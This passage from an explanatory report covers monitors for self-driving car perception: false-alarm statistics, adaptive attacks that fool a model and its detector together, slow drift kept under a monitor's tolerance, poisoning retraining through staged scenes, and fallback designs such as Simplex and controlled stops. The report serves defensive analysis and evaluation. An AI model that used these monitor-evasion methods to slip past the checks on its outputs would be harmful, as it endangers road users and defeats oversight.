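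The perfect result depends on the detector having seen the same three attacks in training. Sahu and colleagues also tried a method that mainly measures how far a picture is from normal ones. It separated the blurred pictures well, but the ghost objects and the interference overlapped with normal driving. So an attack can look normal enough to pass a general monitor and still be easy to recognise for a detector trained on labelled examples of it. Sahu and colleagues didn't test the detector on a fourth attack, so its response to one is unknown.

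The study didn't test the detector on harmless blur, such as rain on a lens, or on images from a real camera. In a simulator, a program adds each attack in much the same way every time, so the detector may have learned to recognise the marks that program leaves. The study also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Of the 4,450 test pairs, 1,780 were normal, and the detector flagged none of them. That doesn't show that it never raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags a fraction p of normal pairs, and the pairs are independent, the probability of seeing no false alarm is

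(1 − p)^1,780

This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 1,780, or 0.17%. So the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.17% at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 72,000 frames an hour, that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. The true rate may be much lower, but this test is too small to show that.

The test is probably smaller than it looks. Its totals fit if the researchers took 445 moments from the drive and made ten versions of each: one with both frames clean, three with only the earlier frame attacked, and six with the current frame attacked. The first four versions count as normal, which gives 4 × 445 = 1,780 pairs. If this is right, only 445 pairs showed completely ordinary driving. The researchers took one pair per second, so these cover about seven and a half minutes on the road. With so few pairs, the rule of three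 allows a false alarm rate of up to 0.67%, or about 485 false alarms an hour.

CyberDet was 98.1% accurate, but it flagged 2.5% of the normal pairs as attacks, which in a car would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Car makers need much lower false-alarm rates. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) gives an example target of one unnecessary high-speed emergency braking per 10,000 hours. If every false alarm made the car brake, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in 720 million frames, at 20 frames per second. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

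A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 0.17% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur only about once in 3,000 hours, and waiting for them would delay the alarm by a tenth of a second. The real improvement would be much smaller because consecutive frames are almost identical. If glare from a wet road triggers the monitor in one frame, it will probably do so in the next twenty.

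### One real alarm in a thousand

Even a very good detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a car meets one attack per million hours of driving, and its monitor catches every attack but also raises one false alarm per thousand hours. In a million hours there will be one real alarm and 1,000 false ones:

share of real alarms = 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

In a fleet of 1.7 million cars, each driving an hour a day, the monitor would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day and fewer than two real ones. Even at one false alarm per 10,000 hours, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm per million hours.

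The attack rate in this example is invented, since nobody has reliable figures. The example also assumes that attacks are spread evenly, which they won't be. If someone puts up a deceptive poster at a junction, every passing car meets it. Twenty alarms from different cars at the same junction are much stronger evidence of an attack than twenty scattered around the country, though something harmless, such as a reflective shop window, could produce the same cluster. A maker that collects alarms from all its cars can look for such clusters, but this doesn't protect the first few cars to pass.

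Ordinary errors are far more common than attacks, so an alarm is much more likely to be right if it signals a possible model error than if it signals an attack. This is a good reason to build monitors mainly to detect errors of any cause and leave investigators to determine intent. The rarity of attacks also affects how drastically a car should react to an alarm. If there are 1,000 false alarms for every attack, slowing down a little each time may be acceptable, but stopping on a motorway each time would cause more harm than the attack.

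In NVIDIA's tests, programs search simulated drives for failures. Topan and colleagues explain that these programs deliberately flag too much, because missing a failure is worse than a false alarm. People then review what the programs have flagged, but a moving car has no time for such a review.

### Monitors in production cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving includes a monitor that the American road-safety regulator calls a degradation detection system. It is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs the driving software and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it when it stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays a Reuters report.

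The regulator suspects that this monitor fails when drivers need it. The agency opened an investigation in October 2024 and escalated it in March 2026. NHTSA (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million cars. Tesla has since changed the system, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

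In July 2026, NHTSA also asked Tesla for more data on whether the system warns drivers early enough to respond (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A correct alarm can be useless if it comes too late. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 56 metres before responding.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't give a failure rate, because the regulator hears about crashes but usually not about cases where the monitor warned the driver in time. Some of the nine may also turn out to have other causes. The case does show that poor visibility, about the easiest kind of trouble for a monitor to recognise, can still be a problem in a car on sale.

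NVIDIA offers monitoring as part of Halos, its collection of safety products for automated cars. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a design in which "independent safety checks" accompany the Alpamayo driving model. In *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles*, the company promises "run-time monitoring and real-time introspection", which presumably means the car also examines the model's internal state. Neither page explains how the checks work, how many errors they catch or how often they raise false alarms.

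Topan and colleagues describe testing in much more detail. They explain how a maker can compare the failure rate in customers' cars with the rate it expected before the release. This can reveal that a model is doing worse than expected across thousands of cars, but only after the failures have happened. To judge the monitor in the car itself, a buyer or regulator would need the maker to disclose at least the share of dangerous errors the monitor catches and the number of false alarms it raises per thousand hours of ordinary driving.

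## Do monitors still work against an attacker who knows about them?

Monitors often fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. Monitors that look for traces of an attack in the picture have a poor record against such attackers. Those that compare an object's label with its size and movement have done better, but researchers have tested few of them against adaptive attacks, and mostly on recordings or in simulators.

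### Deceiving the model and its detector together

To design a deceptive picture, an attacker calculates which small changes push the model towards a wrong answer. If the detector is also a neural network, the attacker can calculate its response to each change in the same way, and can then look for the picture with the lowest total of three terms:

size of the change + a × (how far the model is from the wrong answer) + b × (how suspicious the detector is)

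The numbers a and b set the weight of each goal. The detector adds a term to the attacker's calculation but doesn't change the method.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten published detectors of altered inputs and defeated all of them. One detector was a separate network trained to tell ordinary pictures of handwritten digits from altered ones. It caught 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then treated the digit-reading model and the detector as one network with eleven possible answers, the ten digits and "attack", and searched for altered pictures that this network read as a particular wrong digit. Any such picture fools the model and also passes the detector, because the combined network answers with a digit instead of "attack".

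The search succeeded every time, and the pictures needed only slightly larger changes than before. The average distance from the original, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared brightness changes, rose from 2.05 to 2.31. On small colour photographs it rose by less than 5%. Of the ten detectors, five gave no extra protection against an attacker with full knowledge, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as digits.

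Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious formula for the total often made a detector look much stronger than it was. A failed adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the testers chose a poor formula. The AD² detector made no errors on simulated driving pictures, but it is also a neural network, and its designers didn't test it against any adaptive attacks.

### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

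The gap in difficulty between noticing that a picture is suspicious and working out what it originally showed is smaller than it seems. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size e could turn it into a classifier that withstands changes of size e/2.

Suppose the detector either labels a picture or raises an alarm. It withstands changes of size e to a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. An attacker now changes x by at most e/2. The new classifier works as follows:

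1. It runs the detector on the altered picture. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches all pictures within e/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

The search always finds a picture the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original x, which is within e/2 of the altered picture. The picture it finds is at most e/2 + e/2 = e away from x. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be correct. Error-correcting memory follows the same rule when it can detect two flipped bits but repair only one.

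Nobody could run this classifier in a car. With just 1,000 pixels that could each take three values, it would have to search 3¹⁰⁰⁰ pictures, a number with 478 digits. The proof is still useful for checking other people's claims about detectors. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computing power. A strong claim about detection should therefore be as surprising as the claim about classification it implies.

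Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table lists five of the claims he examined. In it, the size of a change means the most that any single brightness value changes, on a scale of 255 steps.

| Pictures | Change the detector should withstand | Claimed accuracy, at least | Best known classifier at half that change |
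|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 4 steps | 96% | 85% |
| Small photographs | 8 steps | 66% | 79% |
| Small photographs | 20 steps | 81% | 59% |
| Small photographs | 26 steps | 80% | 44% |
| Large photographs | 10 steps | 76% | 30% |

Only the second claim is within what classifiers could already do. In another case, the designers of a detector for handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance from one digit's picture to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could turn a 3 into an 8. Tramèr's main explanation for the inflated claims is that most designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

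The argument doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. A surprising claim may be a real breakthrough, or someone may find a way to gain robustness through computing power alone. The comparison also used the best classifiers of the time, and later ones may be better.

For cars, the proof's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover stickers. The proof requires a measure of size under which two changes of size e/2 never add up to more than e. The usual measure of a patch, the number of altered pixels in one connected area, lacks this property. Two small patches in opposite corners don't make one patch of twice the size, so the search could produce a picture with two patches, and the detector's record with single patches isn't evidence of how it would handle that picture.

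### Secret weights and unreliable signals

An attacker at the roadside usually doesn't know the weights of the car's model or its monitor. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker without this knowledge, who trained a similar detector on similar data, designed an image to get past it, and then tried that image on the real detector. They report that detectors failed against such attackers too.

Without access to the weights of production cars, researchers rarely managed to hide a traffic sign from them, but their fake signs nearly always worked. An owner can test attacks on their own car if its display shows when the monitor reacts. An attacker with the computer on a bench can also extract the key to the weights on Tesla's Hardware 4, and a monitor stored with the model would probably be exposed too. Keeping the model and monitor secret therefore makes an attack slower and more expensive,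 but a carmaker can't count on that secrecy for the life of the car.

Physical signals are also harder to control than pixels in a file. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) displayed deceptive patterns on a screen in the boot of a car and projected others with a 4,000-lumen projector. Both methods often failed outdoors in daylight, so the researchers moved the tests to garages and evening roads. This difficulty matters most for attacks that depend on exact brightness values. It matters less for a fake sign, which only has to resemble a real one, and lidar spoofing has worked at driving speed.

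### Labels that don't fit the object

A sticker can make a model label a car as a pedestrian, but it can't change the car's size or speed. Several monitors rely on this.

Man, Muller and colleagues describe a monitor called PercepGuard in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find and label it. PercepGuard follows the box from frame to frame, predicts from its movement what kind of object it contains, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the label. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the monitor, could try to distort the box as well, so that an object mislabeled as a pedestrian also seems to move like one. PercepGuard therefore also uses information such as the car's own speed, which limits how a box can plausibly grow as the car approaches. It detected 99% of adaptive attacks, with false alarms on 5% of harmless objects.

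Yu and colleagues got worse results when they ran PercepGuard on their own data. It detected 95.9% of ordinary attacks but had a false-alarm rate of 23.3%. One reason was that physical attacks often work only in some frames, so an object seems to jump. PercepGuard also misclassified some cyclists as vehicles. They were promoting a rival method, but Yu and colleagues used PercepGuard's original code and settings.

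Their own monitor, PhySense, estimates each object's size in three dimensions and combines it with surface texture, behaviour and relations to other objects, such as following the car in front. It detected over 99% of ordinary attacks and took 0.037 seconds on average. On two of three datasets, it also flagged about 5% of correct labels as wrong. At that rate, a car that passes 500 road users an hour would get about 25 false alarms an hour, though many would be harmless confusions of cars with trucks.

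Yu and colleagues also ran driving tests with a Tesla Model 3. They used the Tesla only for its cameras and analysed the recordings with research software, so the results don't show how Tesla's own system would have reacted.

PhySense was tested against three adaptive attacks. The first targeted the texture and behaviour checks, and 12% of its patterns got past the monitor at least once. The second used only the final outputs of the model and the monitor to improve the pattern, and 7% got past. The third tried to exploit the monitor's reliance on earlier frames and failed completely. In physical tests, the adaptive patterns rarely worked.

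These are good results, but an attacker needs only one pattern that works. If each pattern has an independent 12% chance of working, an attacker with ten has a 72% chance that at least one works. The attackers may also have chosen the wrong target, since the first attack did not target PhySense's size estimates. Without those estimates, PhySense restored the correct label in only 70.2% of cases instead of 98.3%, a much bigger loss than without texture (87.0%) or behaviour (83.3%). Yu and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough time and computing power could still succeed.

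*VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, uses a separate model to reconstruct each object's components. The monitor compares these components with the object's label, so an attacker has to fool the separate model too.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks the scene without a neural network. It picks out distinctive points in the camera picture, such as corners, and calculates their positions in space. It then uses the car's estimated movement to predict where they should appear in the next frame. A large average error in these predictions suggests that someone has falsified the car's position. If a detected van vanishes from the list of objects while its points are still in the picture, someone may be hiding it. PhyScout runs these checks on an ordinary processor in under 100 milliseconds.

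PhyScout detected every attack in the tests, but in most of these the researchers changed messages inside the driving software instead of deceiving a sensor. The physical test used a small robot moving indoors at 1 metre per second. In the two adaptive tests, the attacker tried to increase the error across the whole picture, which would cause a false alarm. Neither directly tested whether an attacker could hide an object without being noticed. Hiding an object may be easier, because PhyScout then uses only the points on that object, and one patch could cover many of them.

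These monitors can also miss an object that an attack hides from the start. PercepGuard and PhySense check the labels of detected objects, and an undetected object has no label. PhyScout looks for objects that disappear after the car has detected them.

A patient attacker can also exploit the tolerance that every such check needs. *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants*, a study of robot vehicles driving in a group, describes a slow attack that SAVIOR, an earlier monitor, doesn't detect. Suppose a monitor accepts errors of up to 10 centimetres per frame. At 20 frames a second, an attacker who adds 1 centimetre of error to each frame moves the car's estimated position by 2 metres in ten seconds, more than half the width of a lane. The study found that comparing different sensors can help reveal such an attack.

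### Deceiving the camera and the lidar at once

Comparing sensors works well if the attacker can reach only one of them. A printed sticker, for example, barely changes the shape the lidar measures.

A solid object can affect both camera and lidar, because its shape determines both the camera picture and the laser returns. Yu and colleagues cite *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), in which Yulong Cao and colleagues altered the shape of traffic cones to attack systems that combine the two sensors. The attacker makes one object and needs no equipment at the roadside. If the object goes undetected in both the camera and the lidar data, a monitor that compares the two raises no alarm.

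The newer monitors have not been shown to stop this attack. Yu and colleagues studied only attacks on one kind of sensor. When they tested PhySense with lidar and no attack, its accuracy fell to 85.6% because the lidar software sometimes missed objects. A second sensor is still worth having because it rules out most sticker and laser attacks, but it doesn't make deception impossible.

### Guarantees against patches

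Certified defences avoid the contest between attackers and testers by proving that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer. Yan and Yin explain the best-known method, randomised smoothing. The computer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

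R = (s ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here s is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1, s = 0.25, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, then R is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58. R is a distance, like the 2.05 in the digit experiment. A sticker that changes 1,000 brightness values by 0.5 each moves the image a distance of √(1,000 × 0.25) ≈ 15.8, about 27 times the distance the guarantee covers.

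Stickers need a different proof. One method, derandomised smoothing, has the network classify narrow strips of the picture separately and counts each result as a vote. A picture of a sign 224 pixels wide gives 224 strips, one starting at each column, each 20 pixels wide and wrapping around at the edge where necessary. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 of them. If "stop sign" gets 170 votes and "speed limit" 54, an attacker who switches 51 votes to "speed limit" still loses by 119 to 105. The answer is therefore safe from every patch of that width, including ones not yet invented. If the vote is 150 to 74, the answer may well be right, but it isn't guaranteed.

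On a stop sign 75 centimetres across, a sticker 32 pixels wide would measure about 11 centimetres. A 25-centimetre sticker could touch 94 strips, so the guarantee would require at least 207 of the 224 votes. Each strip shows less than 7 centimetres of the sign, and the network would have to recognise the sign from nearly all of them. The guarantee therefore covers fewer signs as stickers get larger, and judging by strips also makes the network less accurate on clean signs. If computation is proportional to area, processing the 224 strips takes about 20 times as much computation as one ordinary run.

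Xu and colleagues object that certified defences compete with the car's other functions for the graphics processor. These defences also lose accuracy, which is at least as serious a problem. Tramèr cites a certified classifier that could guarantee the correct answer for only 39% of small photographs, even when changes were limited to 4 brightness steps out of 255. Ordinary classifiers label about 95% of such photographs correctly when nobody attacks them.

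Even a good certificate for signs covers only a patch of limited size on a real sign that the car has already located. It does not cover a poster that the network misclassifies as a sign, or a laser aimed at the lidar. Certified methods may suit a slow second check on a few important signs, but they take too much computation and cover too few attacks to protect everything the car detects.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

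If a car stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm, an attacker can stop it by triggering the alarm. The usual definition of a good detector doesn't account for this. Under Tramèr's definition, for example, a detector succeeds if it rejects every altered picture, even those the model would have read correctly. A sticker too weak to fool the model could therefore stop traffic.

Comparing sensors makes it harder for an attacker to deceive the car but easier to cause false alarms. Suppose a car compares three sensors, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of deceiving each one. The chance of deceiving all three, so that they can agree on a false scene, is 12.5%. The chance of deceiving only one or two, so that the sensors disagree, is 75%. In practice the gap may be wider, because blinding a camera with a bright lamp takes less skill than making it report something false.

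Attackers don't necessarily need to exploit a monitor to make a car brake or stop. Ben Nassi and colleagues stopped a Tesla with a sign on a billboard. According to Xu and colleagues, Nassi's team also made a Tesla brake for a pedestrian projected onto the road. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines how physical attacks on the planning software can make a self-driving car too cautious to continue. Xu and colleagues warn that forced braking on a motorway can lead to a rear-end collision.

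PhyScout's two adaptive tests are useful evidence because the researchers tried to provoke alarms in both. In one picture of a junction, they had to move more than 62% of the distinctive points to disturb the result. They also designed patches to increase the error, but the average error stayed below 5, while the alarm thresholds range from 10 to 40. One reported average is higher than the maximum given for the same patches, so at least one figure is wrong, but none is near a threshold.

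Few other designers have tested their monitors this way. They should, because the two attacks call for opposite adjustments. A higher threshold makes alarms harder to provoke, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to go unnoticed.

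## What should happen when a check fails or a monitor raises an alarm?

The car should take the mildest action that removes the danger, which on a fast road is rarely an immediate stop. A phone can stay off after failing a start-up check, but a moving car needs constant steering, so something else must be ready to take over before the main computer stops driving.

### From a failed start to a doubtful picture

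The right response depends on how sure the computer can be that something is wrong, and on whether the car is moving.

| Event | How certain is the fault? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A boot check fails while the car is parked | Almost certain | Try the backup copy, then leave automated driving off |
| The computer restarts on the road | Certain | A second computer drives until the first has passed its checks |
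| A checksum reveals a corrupted weight | Almost certain | Stop using that network, reload the damaged part and check it again |
| A monitor flags one camera frame | Doubtful, since most such alarms are false | Rely on other sensors and earlier frames, and slow down if the alarm persists |

A carmaker can choose how strictly a parked car responds to a failed check. The chip company NXP lets carmakers that use one of its car processors define the "sanctions" for a program that fails its check. For a private car, it seems best to block automated driving but allow manual driving, so the owner can still drive home. A robotaxi without a driver has to stay where it is.

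Restarting a compromised control unit removes an intruder's program that exists only in working memory, but the intruder can return through the same flaw. The car also keeps moving during the restart, and at 100 km/h it travels 278 metres in ten seconds. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) reviews earlier methods for repairing a car's control units. One puts a compromised unit into a "safe mode" before restarting it. Another restores the previous software, but only if the new version fails its checks during installation. None of these methods accounts for what the car is doing, because the unit doesn't share its condition with the rest of the vehicle. A steering unit could therefore restart halfway round a bend and do more harm than the intruder.

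### Two computers in one car

The most direct way to keep driving after a fault is to carry a second computer. *A look under our trunk* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, compares the car's computer to two independent engines that normally share the work, each able to take over if the other fails. In Waymo's earlier design, described in *Building in layers of safety* (2016), the second computer only monitored the first and, if needed, pulled over or stopped the car, avoiding places such as the middle of an intersection. A car with that design must end its trip after any serious fault. Two full computers could let it continue to a better stopping place, though Waymo doesn't specify how much of its software one half can run alone.

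Waymo also lists a second steering motor, a second braking system and independent power supplies. A spare computer would be of little use without them. NVIDIA gives redundancy as a reason for its platform's second chip.

If two computers disagree, a stored test image with a known answer can show which one has a damaged chip or model weight. This test can't help with design faults that both computers share, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as common in learned components. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point to nuclear power stations, where adding emergency generators is not enough and some must have a different design.

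### A simple controller behind a learned one

Engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture for trying out new controllers on dangerous machinery, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller if the high-performance controller's next action might be unsafe. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can switch back once the system is safe and stable.

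The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still rescue the situation. Suppose the simple controller only brakes in a straight line. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, it needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The learned controller may drive towards a stationary van until the gap shrinks to 20 metres, and then the monitor must take over. If engineers can guarantee only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road may be wet, the distance rises to 28 metres. The monitor then has to interrupt sooner, which reduces performance even when the road is dry.

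In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this drawback by keeping several verified controllers and working out which states each can recover from in the current situation. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when the main controller was a network trained by imitation. The robot was following a path, which is far simpler than driving in traffic.

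The braking calculation also assumes that the monitor has the van's correct position. If a laser hides the van from the only software that locates obstacles, the monitor treats the gap as infinite and never switches. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors and memory among the things engineers must examine before relying on a Simplex design. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* applies the design to perception, using a simpler method of detecting obstacles to back up the learned one.

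NVIDIA sells a similar system for production cars, called NVIDIA DRIVE AV, which runs conventional perception and planning software beside an end-to-end model that turns sensor data directly into driving. According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this arrangement. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also mentions a "policy and safety evaluator", which presumably decides when to trust the model. NVIDIA gives no figures for how often the conventional system takes over or how often it should have. Kani points to the CLA's top score from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating body, but that score also covers crash protection and is weak evidence of how well the car switches between the two systems.

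Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer that checks the path its learned model proposes. The same model also supplies information for this check, so the check could miss a pedestrian that the model missed. In that case, Waymo's independent collision-avoidance systems, which can slow or stop the car, are probably the better protection.

### Handing over, or stopping

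If the car has a driver, it can ask them to take over. NVIDIA's software watches for drowsiness and distraction to make the handover safer, and Tesla's warns the driver when visibility is poor. Handover suits problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to understand the road, the car must drive itself for those ten seconds, so it still needs a second system.

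A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so its last resort is a controlled stop, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. Waymo tells passengers that its cars will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road, and that it will send roadside assistance if needed.

"Minimal risk" means only the lowest risk available at the time. Kröger and Brettin write that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, that the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk, and that a stop in town is less critical because other traffic is slower. A remote operator may then try to move the car, but the connection could drop halfway or the faulty car could swerve into a worse position. They argue that if a car can't stop acceptably on some stretch of road, perhaps it shouldn't drive itself there. Their analysis is based on discussions among at most eight specialists rather than crash data,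 but two incidents support it.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites reports that some people were trapped for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the taxis stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's servers, and that several other cars ran into them. Baidu had not published a cause when a limited service resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

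Waymo's cars caused a similar blockage in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off the traffic lights. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, says the cars should have treated each dark junction as a four-way stop, but several stood still at the same junctions. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of at least two minutes that day. The remote helpers couldn't keep up, people had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

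As far as anyone has shown, neither incident was an attack. But if cars stop where they are when they lose contact with their servers, an attacker who could cut a fleet off might get the same result without breaking into any car.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

The Connected Dependability Cage links monitors to graded responses. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for the car's perception system that has two monitors.

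The function monitor compares the outputs of several learned models that run side by side, such as one that uses the camera and one that uses lidar. It checks only objects inside a "safe zone", an area around the car that changes with its speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about a distant lorry that only one sensor detects. If the models' outputs for an object's type, distance or size differ by more than a set tolerance, the monitor excludes the model that differs from the majority, and the car continues with the others.

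The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to detect scenes unlike the training data. When it detects one, the car should stop relying on the learned models and switch to a simpler method without AI. This method groups nearby lidar points into clusters, then fits boxes to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop. If the car can't resolve the problem, a person in a remote control centre can change its driving mode, stop it or drive it.

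Either monitor also starts a recording of the sensor data and the models' answers, which the developers use for retraining.

Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. For the first test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera model detected a truck but the lidar model detected no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop when the box entered its safe zone. In the second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the model on the recording, it classified the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm.

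These demonstrations don't include rates of missed objects or false alarms. The first test used only two models, which can't form a majority when they disagree, so it couldn't show the car excluding one model and driving on. The switch to the simpler method, the most important part of the design, was also still untested. That method may struggle with the second scene, since a person lying down doesn't look much like an upright cylinder.

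Retraining on recordings also carries a security risk, because someone can get pictures into the training data by staging strange scenes in front of the cars. A person should therefore check what each recording shows before the developers use it.

### When is it worth stopping?

Let q be the probability that an alarm is real. Let C be the extra harm of continuing instead of stopping if it is real, and S the harm of stopping if it is false. The car should stop if

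q × C > (1 − q) × S

which is the same as q > S ÷ (C + S).

In an invented example on a motorway without a hard shoulder, continuing with a model that has really failed causes 100 units of harm on average, and stopping in the lane causes 20 whether or not the alarm is real. Stopping therefore avoids 80 units of harm if the alarm is real (C) and causes 20 if it is false (S), so the car should stop only if the probability that the alarm is real (q) is above 20%. If one alarm in a hundred is real, the expected benefit of stopping is 0.8 units and the expected harm from stopping for a false alarm is 19.8, so the car should keep going.

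In a car park at walking pace, continuing might cause 5 units of harm, and a needless stop might cause 0.01, mostly annoyance. C is then 4.99, and the car should stop if q is above 0.2%. For the same alarm, with q at 1%, the two sides are 0.05 and 0.0099, so the car should stop. The emergency stops in the ID.3 tests were reasonable for a car park, but the same reaction could be dangerous on a motorway.

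A car usually has more than two options, and it can compare the expected harm of each. The next table uses the same scale for a motorway that does have a hard shoulder.

| Action | Harm if real | Harm if false | Expected harm, q = 1% | Expected harm, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Slow down and leave a larger gap | 60 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| Pull onto the hard shoulder | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
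| Stop in the lane | 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At 1% the car should slow down, and at 10% it should pull over. It can therefore start with a mild response and go further if the next few seconds confirm the alarm. Someone who triggers alarms on purpose also gains less this way.

The numbers are hard to choose. S, for example, depends on what other cars do. One taxi stopped on a ring road is a hazard, but a hundred can also block the tow trucks. A maker should therefore calculate S for the whole fleet whenever one cause, such as a lost connection, could stop many cars together.

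### Watching the whole fleet

The team that compares alarms from all of a maker's cars is usually called a security operations centre. Besides clusters of alarms at one junction, it can look for alarms from cars with the same software version, which may mean the release is faulty. Repeated alarms from one car suggest a broken sensor or tampering.

Suppose a fleet produces 1,700 false alarms a day, spread evenly over 100,000 junctions. Each junction gets 0.017 a day on average. Somewhere in the network, chance alone would produce three alarms at one junction on the same day about once every 12 days, and four about once every eight years. Four alarms at one junction in a day would therefore be a good reason to send someone to look. In reality, busy junctions would need a higher threshold.

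The maker's next step depends on the cause. If a deceptive poster is to blame, the maker can warn other cars about the location within minutes and ask the local authority to remove the poster. If someone has extracted the key that identifies one board, the maker's servers can refuse that key at once, but the genuine car also loses its connection until it gets a new key or board. A stolen software-signing key is much worse, because every car must be updated to reject it, including those that have been in a garage without reception for months. The maker can also switch off a function remotely, as Tesla did with Full Self-Driving.

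### Why repairs can take months

Sending an update is quick if the maker wrote the software and the car can install it over the air. Software from suppliers takes longer. For example, OpenSynergy learned of the PerfektBlue flaws in its Bluetooth software in May 2024 and sent its customers a fix that September, according to its *PerfektBlue* (2025). CyberScoop reports that some carmakers had still not received the fix in June 2025. It had to go through both the company that builds the infotainment unit and the carmaker, and each has its own products to adapt and test.

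A fix for a serious flaw in Apple's CarPlay, which shows a phone's apps on the car's screen, was similarly delayed. Apple released the fix on 31 March 2025, but no carmaker had installed it by mid-September, according to Dataconomy's *Apple CarPlay vulnerability leaves vehicles exposed due to slow patch adoption* (2025).

Both cases concern infotainment. The eSync Alliance, an industry group that promotes a shared system for remote updates, claims that the problem is worse for brakes, steering and driver assistance. Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* reports its reasons: these units come from specialist suppliers with different update methods, many can only be updated in a workshop, and a car may stay exposed for months. The explanation is plausible, but the group benefits if carmakers believe it, and the article gives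 no count of affected cars or measured delays.

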